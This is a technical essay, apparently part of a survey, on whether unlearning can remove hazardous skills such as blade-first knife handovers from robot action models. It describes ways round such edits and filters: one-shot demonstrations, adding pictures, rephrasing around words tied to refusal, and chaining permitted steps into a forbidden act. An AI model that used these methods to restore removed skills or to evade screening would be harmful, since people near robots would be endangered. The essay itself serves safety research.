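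Rehearsal might help against a careless owner who includes a few blade-first recordings among safe ones. The developer could simulate this mixed training and reward the policy for still offering the handle afterwards. MoRE's edits are short, so ten times the computation per step would be practical. But the simulated attack would have to be long enough, and sixteen steps are very few compared with the thousands that Peng and colleagues used to fine-tune OpenVLA.

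Deletable modules probably suit robot models best, since many developers already train robot skills as adapters. A company could train its base policy without hazardous skills, such as cutting with a powered blade, and put each one in its own adapter. Factories could buy the blade adapter, while household robots would ship without it. The company would have to leave the file off those robots, because a module that is only switched off is easy to switch on again. In GRAM, raising a module's weight from zero to one fully restored the capability.

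Deleting the adapter removes only what the adapter alone has learned. If the shared backbone's pretraining data included powered cutting, or if the backbone learned most of the movement from similar tasks, much of the skill would remain. A relearning test with a suitable control could show how much.

Absorption might help with careless recordings that a reviewer misses. If a forget adapter learned from labelled blade-first handovers, training on unlabelled ones might also change mostly that adapter. But in a robot dataset, almost every frame of an unsafe handover looks like a frame from a safe one, so the policy may struggle to tell them apart. The adapter could then absorb ordinary handovers as well, and the robot would lose them when the developer deleted the adapter.

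The policy also has to behave safely once the module is gone. Shilov and colleagues trained the rest of the network with the reserved weights set to zero, and Ward and colleagues included some training with the forget adapter switched off. Without that training, performance on the intended task fell nearly to zero in two of Ward and colleagues' six toy environments. A language model that fails this way gives a poor answer, but a robot arm might reach for the knife and then move unpredictably. The developer would therefore need to train the remaining weights on safe handovers in the scenes that used to activate the module.

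## How new context can restore a skill without changing the weights

A user who cannot change a policy's weights still controls much of its input. An instruction, picture or demonstration can supply information that an edit removed, or trigger a skill in a way that the edit did not block. A user or a planning program can also split a forbidden act into permitted steps and have the policy carry them out. Some of these methods would work even on a policy that had never trained on the unsafe demonstrations.

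### The argument from in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from explanations or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this ability undermines unlearning as a way to control what a language model can do.

1. The developer wants the model to be unable to do a certain thing. Information in the prompt therefore matters as much as information in the weights.
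2. Forbidden knowledge consists of simpler pieces, and permitted tasks need many of the same pieces.
3. The developer has to leave those pieces in the model, or it will fail at the permitted tasks.
4. The model can put the pieces together when a prompt explains how.

They illustrate this with a model that knows what ears, eyes and tails are, and what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can then write that a certain word means a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. With M for the original model, M′ for the unlearned one and x for a forbidden question,

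M′(explanation + x) ≈ M(x).

Better unlearning doesn't help, because a model that was never trained on the word "tiger" can use the same explanation. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

This argument is conceptual, without experiments, and it depends on the last premise, because a model that learns poorly from context may not be able to use the explanation. The user also has to know the missing information. Defining a word takes one sentence, but someone who can write out a long technical procedure already knows most of what the model could have told them.

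That second limit is less reassuring for robots. Almost everyone knows how to hold out a knife blade-first, and the harm comes from the robot doing it. A user therefore only needs a way to convey the movement to the policy, and doesn't need to learn anything from it.

### Demonstrations as input

Most VLAs have no obvious place for a demonstration in their input. OpenVLA, for example, takes one image and one instruction. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) write in *RICL* that VLAs trained by imitation do not naturally learn in context, and they developed a way to add this ability after that training.

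The method starts with a version of π0-FAST and retrains its language model on 400 demonstrations of 20 pick-and-place tasks. Each training example shows the current scene along with four similar moments from other demonstrations of the same task, including the actions that followed. To teach the finished policy a new task, a user records and stores 20 demonstrations. At each step, the system finds the four stored moments whose camera images most resemble the current image and adds them to the input.

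The policy's output combines the closest stored action with the network's own prediction:

output = e^(−λd) · stored action + (1 − e^(−λd)) · network's prediction

Here d is the distance between the current image and the stored one, and λ sets how quickly the stored action's weight falls as d grows. Suppose that weight is 0.9, and an unlearning edit has cut the network's probability for that action token to 0.01. The combined probability is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.90. In a scene that closely matches the demonstration, this design would largely bypass the edit. However, copying the closest stored action at every step did poorly in Sridhar and colleagues' tests, so the network's contribution still matters.

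The eight test tasks involved objects or movements that were rare or absent in the training data, such as dragging a squeegee. The original policy completed 2 of 80 rollouts and the retrained one completed 25.

### Robots that imitate a single demonstration

Several systems from 2026 need much less material. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *ICLR*) trained a transformer policy on 825 real demonstrations of poking and pick-and-place, then gave it one demonstration of each new task. The new tasks were also poking or pick-and-place, but with new objects or new combinations. The policy predicts the gripper's path across the camera image before it predicts the action.

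In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) extended the memory of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 to about 8,000 time steps. They trained it to assemble toy circuits in 20 configurations, then showed it one video of a person assembling a configuration it had not trained on. This is a borderline case of learning from context, because gradient descent updates a small set of "fast weights" while the robot watches and acts. The other weights stay fixed, and the fast weights return to their starting values before the next rollout.

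Two companies reported broader results in August 2026. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the prompt is a 3-to-12-second recording of sensor readings and actions. In Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the prompt is a video of a person doing a task that may last ten minutes.

| System | Prompt | Trained to use demonstrations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
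| RICL | 20 demonstrations, four moments at a time | yes | 31% of rollouts, against 2.5% before |
| ICLR | one demonstration | yes | 72% on poking, 60% on pick-and-place |
| RoboTTT | one human video | yes | 6 of 10 rollouts |
| GEN-1.5 | one short recording | no | 59% of rollouts on ten simple tasks |
| S1 | one human video | yes | 66% of steps on unseen tasks |

The figures measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues gave half a point for picking up an object without placing it correctly. Skild AI's staff stepped in after each failure to grade every step, so 66 percent is the success rate per step, not the share of tasks the robot finished alone. At that rate, a robot with one independent chance at each step would finish a ten-step task about 1.6 percent of the time. S1 often retries after a mistake, which would raise that number.

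GEN-1.5 is the most important case for unlearning because Generalist AI did not train it to learn from demonstrations. The ability appeared after more than eight months of training on large amounts of physical interaction data. A developer who removes a skill from such a model can't assume the model is unable to learn from demonstrations just because nobody trained it to. Recordings made in a simulator also worked as prompts, so the demonstration doesn't have to come from a real robot.

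Teaching a robot this way is also quick. Skild AI's robot started potting a plant 11 minutes after staff began recording the demonstration. On unseen tasks, one video helped S1 as much as about 380 training demonstrations helped a comparable policy that takes instructions in words.

### When context does not help

Adding demonstrations can also make a policy worse. In *ICI-VLA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave retrieved demonstrations to VLA-0, a model that writes its actions as ordinary text, and its success rate on LIBERO fell from 94.5 to 71.5 percent. Their own model reached 97.7 percent with three short demonstrations, after an extra training step that hid parts of the correct action to discourage the model from simply continuing a sequence. The test tasks could appear in its training data, so the higher score is not evidence that it learned new skills from context.

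*RA-VLA* (2026) also reports that existing methods struggle to turn a demonstration into precise actions. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), earlier work found no overall gain from a single demonstration when a language model controlled the robot directly.

It is also hard to tell how much a policy takes from its context. In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) applied the RICL method to π0-FAST on 25 LIBERO tasks. The policy succeeded in 40 percent of 250 rollouts when given demonstrations chosen by image similarity. It still succeeded in 26 percent when given random demonstrations, although only 4 percent of those came from the right task. The main comparison has no run without demonstrations, so some of this success may come from skills already in the weights.

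Demonstrations of related tasks seem to help too. In one successful rollout, the robot had to put milk in a basket, and for most of the task the retrieved examples showed it moving soup or tomato sauce. If this carries over to unsafe skills, removing every blade-first handover from a library of demonstrations may not be enough, because a recording of the robot gripping a spoon by its handle and holding it out shows nearly the same movement.

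### What this means for an edited policy

Context is a limited threat to OpenVLA and π0.5 as released because neither accepts a demonstration as input, but an owner could add that ability by retraining the policy with a method such as RICL. RICL's 400 training demonstrations were all harmless, so a company might retrain an edited policy this way just to make it easier to teach. Nobody appears to have tested whether a removed skill can then return through a demonstration.

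As in a relearning test, researchers would need a control policy that had never learned the skill. They could give the same single blade-first demonstration to this policy and to the edited one. If both performed the handover, better unlearning would not solve the problem.

Some policies take other kinds of context that could restore a skill. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter VLA on good and bad recordings, including failures. Labels in the input give each recording's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot runs, the operator sets the labels to high quality and no mistakes. The model can therefore learn from poor data without copying it by default, but a user who controls the labels could presumably ask for the poor behaviour. A developer who relies on such labels to keep unsafe recordings from affecting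 the robot has suppressed the unsafe behaviour, not removed it.

### Skills that return with a picture

An edit can also hold for one kind of input and fail for another. Liu, Duan and colleagues studied this in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) with two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (8 billion). They trained both models to classify memes as hateful or harmless in one dataset, and to classify Covid memes by degree of harm in another. They then grouped the memes by the meaning of their text and chose some groups as the forget set.

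The approach that needs the least compute edits the language backbone using text alone, then reconnects it to the unchanged image encoder and projector. After this edit, accuracy on the forget set often fell when the model received only a meme's text, but the model could often classify the same memes correctly again when it also received the picture.

Applying unlearning to the whole model did not reliably solve the problem. The table shows InternVL3's accuracy on the forget set after this unlearning. Lower accuracy means more forgetting.

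| Method | Hateful memes: text only, with picture | Covid memes: text only, with picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascent with a retain term | 46.7%, 64.1% | 34.9%, 8.6% |
| NPO | 39.4%, 73.3% | 35.3%, 8.9% |
| RMU | 60.0%, 77.1% | 32.3%, 10.0% |
| Stochastic Meta-Unlearning | 5.8%, 18.2% | 4.3%, 8.4% |

On the hateful memes, a text-only test would have made NPO look far more thorough than it was. On the Covid memes, accuracy was lower with pictures than without, but the first three methods had also damaged the model. With pictures, its accuracy on memes it should have retained was only 23 to 28 percent. On Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on the hateful memes after NPO was about 64 percent with or without pictures. So pictures don't always bring the material back, and a text-only test can make unlearning look either more or less thorough than it is.

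Stochastic Meta-Unlearning prepares the backbone in advance so that a text-only edit will also hold with pictures. In an inner loop, it applies four steps of text-only unlearning to the backbone's weights θ, which gives θ₄. In an outer loop, it puts the edited backbone back into the full model F, measures forgetting and retained accuracy on pictures, and changes the starting weights to improve them:

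θ ← θ − β · ∇_θ L_outer(F with θ₄)

Here β is the step size. The method varies the material to be forgotten during this preparation so the same starting weights can be reused for later requests. Across both models and datasets, accuracy averaged 9.2 percent on the forget set and 75.2 percent on the retained memes.

The low forget score may be a fault, though. The memes have only two possible labels, hateful or not, so guessing would give about 50 percent if both were equally common. A model that is right 5.8 percent of the time must almost always give the wrong label, unless most of its answers are unreadable. If the answers are readable, reversing them would recover the right labels. A model retrained without those memes would probably score much higher, because it would have learned about hatefulness from the remaining ones.

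Liu, Duan and colleagues also report that editing the image side works badly, but most of their figures for that test are identical to those for editing the whole Qwen2.5-VL model. One of the two tables may contain an error, so the test is poor evidence against image-side edits.

Developers should test the assembled robot policy with its cameras on. A developer might edit a VLA's backbone, ask it in writing how to pass a knife, and get a safe answer. But the developer can infer little from that answer about what the robot will do when it also sees a knife and an open hand.

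### Small changes in wording

The effect of safety training can also depend on wording that has little to do with the danger. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined vision-language models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. In the training data, some ordinary words appeared mostly in requests the model should refuse, and others mostly in requests it should answer. The models had partly learned to refuse or answer based on those words.

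Harmful requests almost never got past the refusal unchanged, but more than half did within a few attempts at rephrasing them around a word from the second group. Rephrasing without such a word had little effect. The same shortcut made the models refuse harmless requests that contained a word from the first group.

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as the remedy. NPO and RMU train against the harmful answers themselves instead of pairing requests with a standard refusal, so the model has less opportunity to learn the shortcut. Chen and colleagues report that unlearning cut the success rate of attacks by up to 60 percent and unnecessary refusals by more than 84 percent. This is a point in favour of unlearning over simple refusal training, although in other experiments NPO and RMU both left knowledge that fine-tuning could recover.

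Unlearning in a robot policy can have a similar weakness if every forget example uses the same phrase. The policy may learn to perform poorly when told "hand over the knife" but still make the same movement when told "pass me that". Developers can reduce this risk by varying the instructions in both the forget set and the retain set, so that no word distinguishes the two sets.

### A forbidden act made of permitted steps

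Suppose a developer wants to stop a kitchen robot from heating a metal bowl in a microwave, which can cause sparks. The task has six steps: open the door, grasp the bowl, lift it, place it inside, close the door, and press start. The robot needs each step for other tasks, such as washing metal bowls and heating soup in glass ones.

As with the knife, retraining without recordings of the forbidden act might not be enough, because the policy could still combine picking up metal bowls with putting dishes in microwaves. A planner can send it the six steps in order without ever mentioning the forbidden combination.

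Recent robot models can combine skills in this way. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 spoken instructions one step at a time, and it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.7, had collected no demonstrations of that task. Asking for the whole task did not work. Ai and colleagues then used the recorded coaching to train a high-level policy that issues the steps itself, and the robot did about as well without a person coaching it.

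In another test, similar to the bowl example, the training data showed the robot moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. π0.7 could still do the reverse when a second model supplied pictures of what each step should achieve. Leaving a combination out of the training data is therefore weak protection against the robot performing it.

A robot can also chain demonstrations. Generalist AI put two separate recordings in GEN-1.5's context, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot performed both in sequence and generated the movements between them itself. These movements would be the same whether the robot was helping the pouch's owner or stealing from them.

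### Whether a skill defined by its consequences can be deleted

In these examples, the act is forbidden because of its result, which depends on facts such as what the bowl is made of. Each movement that leads to the result is also used for permitted purposes. If a policy can perform each movement on request, it can produce the result when somebody puts the requests in order. Deleting the skill would require deleting at least one of these movements, along with the permitted tasks that need it.

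This argument has a gap, because the camera shows the dangerous combination when the robot holds a metal bowl in front of an open microwave. A developer could train the policy to put the bowl down in that situation and leave the separate skills intact. This would be a learned response to danger, as in ShieldVLA, and it would work as long as the policy recognised the situation.

But the robot can't always see the relevant facts. A metal spoon may be inside a covered plastic tub. Once the microwave door is shut, the robot may see only the start button, and a policy with no memory of earlier images can't determine what is inside. A person could also put the bowl in and ask the robot only to press start. Editing how the policy responds to images couldn't help then, because the image would be the same for a safe dish.

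A more general reply is that removal can make the act harder even if it can't make it impossible. If the robot succeeds at each of the six steps 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, it completes the act about 74 percent of the time. If an edit cuts its success at one step to 10 percent, the total falls to about 8 percent. This protection works best when the hazardous act needs precision that little other work requires. In the microwave example, the edit would also stop the robot from heating most meals, and a person could do the difficult step by hand.

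Removing know-how has a similar limit. A policy that knows nothing about a complicated procedure can't plan it, but a separate language model or a person can supply the plan. Removal protects better against techniques that are hard to put into words, such as handling a delicate joint by feel, because a planner that sends only text can't convey them. This protection is weaker if the policy can learn from demonstrations.

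Removing a robot's ability to recognise a hazardous object can also help, since a robot that can't find a metal bowl can't pick it up. But this can backfire if the robot still sees the object and no longer recognises what makes it hazardous. It could fail to notice that the bowl is metal, or mistake a knife for a spoon.

### Safeguards outside the policy

The danger comes from combining movements, so part of the protection has to come from something that can check several movements together.

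Instruction screening is the simplest option. A program blocks requests for a forbidden result before they reach the policy. It can stop "heat the soup in the metal bowl", but if it checks each request separately, it will pass "pick up the bowl" and "press start", so it needs a record of earlier requests. If the robot accepts demonstrations or goal pictures, the program has to check those too. Shumailov and colleagues consider such filtering necessary but expect it to be limited, because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

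A planner check works on the expected result of each step. The system keeps a list of objects, their materials and where they are, predicts how the next step would change that list, and allows the step only if

predicted state after the step ∉ dangerous states.

If "metal in a running microwave" is among the dangerous states, the check blocks the start button even when all six requests sounded harmless. It can keep track of the bowl after the door closes, which a policy acting on a single image cannot do. But it works only if it identifies the metal and its record is updated when people move objects. It offers no protection if a user can send subtasks directly to the policy.

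Runtime limits apply to the robot's movement, whatever instruction or demonstration led to it. A controller can cap the arm's speed and force, or keep the gripper out of a zone around a person's face. Rewording a request doesn't get around these limits, because they don't depend on interpreting what the user wants. They suit dangers that sensors can measure, such as a fast swing near someone's head. A speed limit doesn't stop the robot from carrying the metal bowl to the microwave slowly and gently.

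Unlearning can reduce how often these safeguards have to act, but both may fail at the same time. If an enamelled steel bowl looks like china, the policy's learned avoidance and the planner check may both fail, especially if they use the same image encoder. An independent sensor, such as a metal detector in the microwave, would add more protection than a second check on the same image.

A company that runs the policy on its own servers can enforce the screening and the planner check, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave both out. Protection then depends on how much harder unlearning made the skill to restore and on limits built into the arm's hardware.
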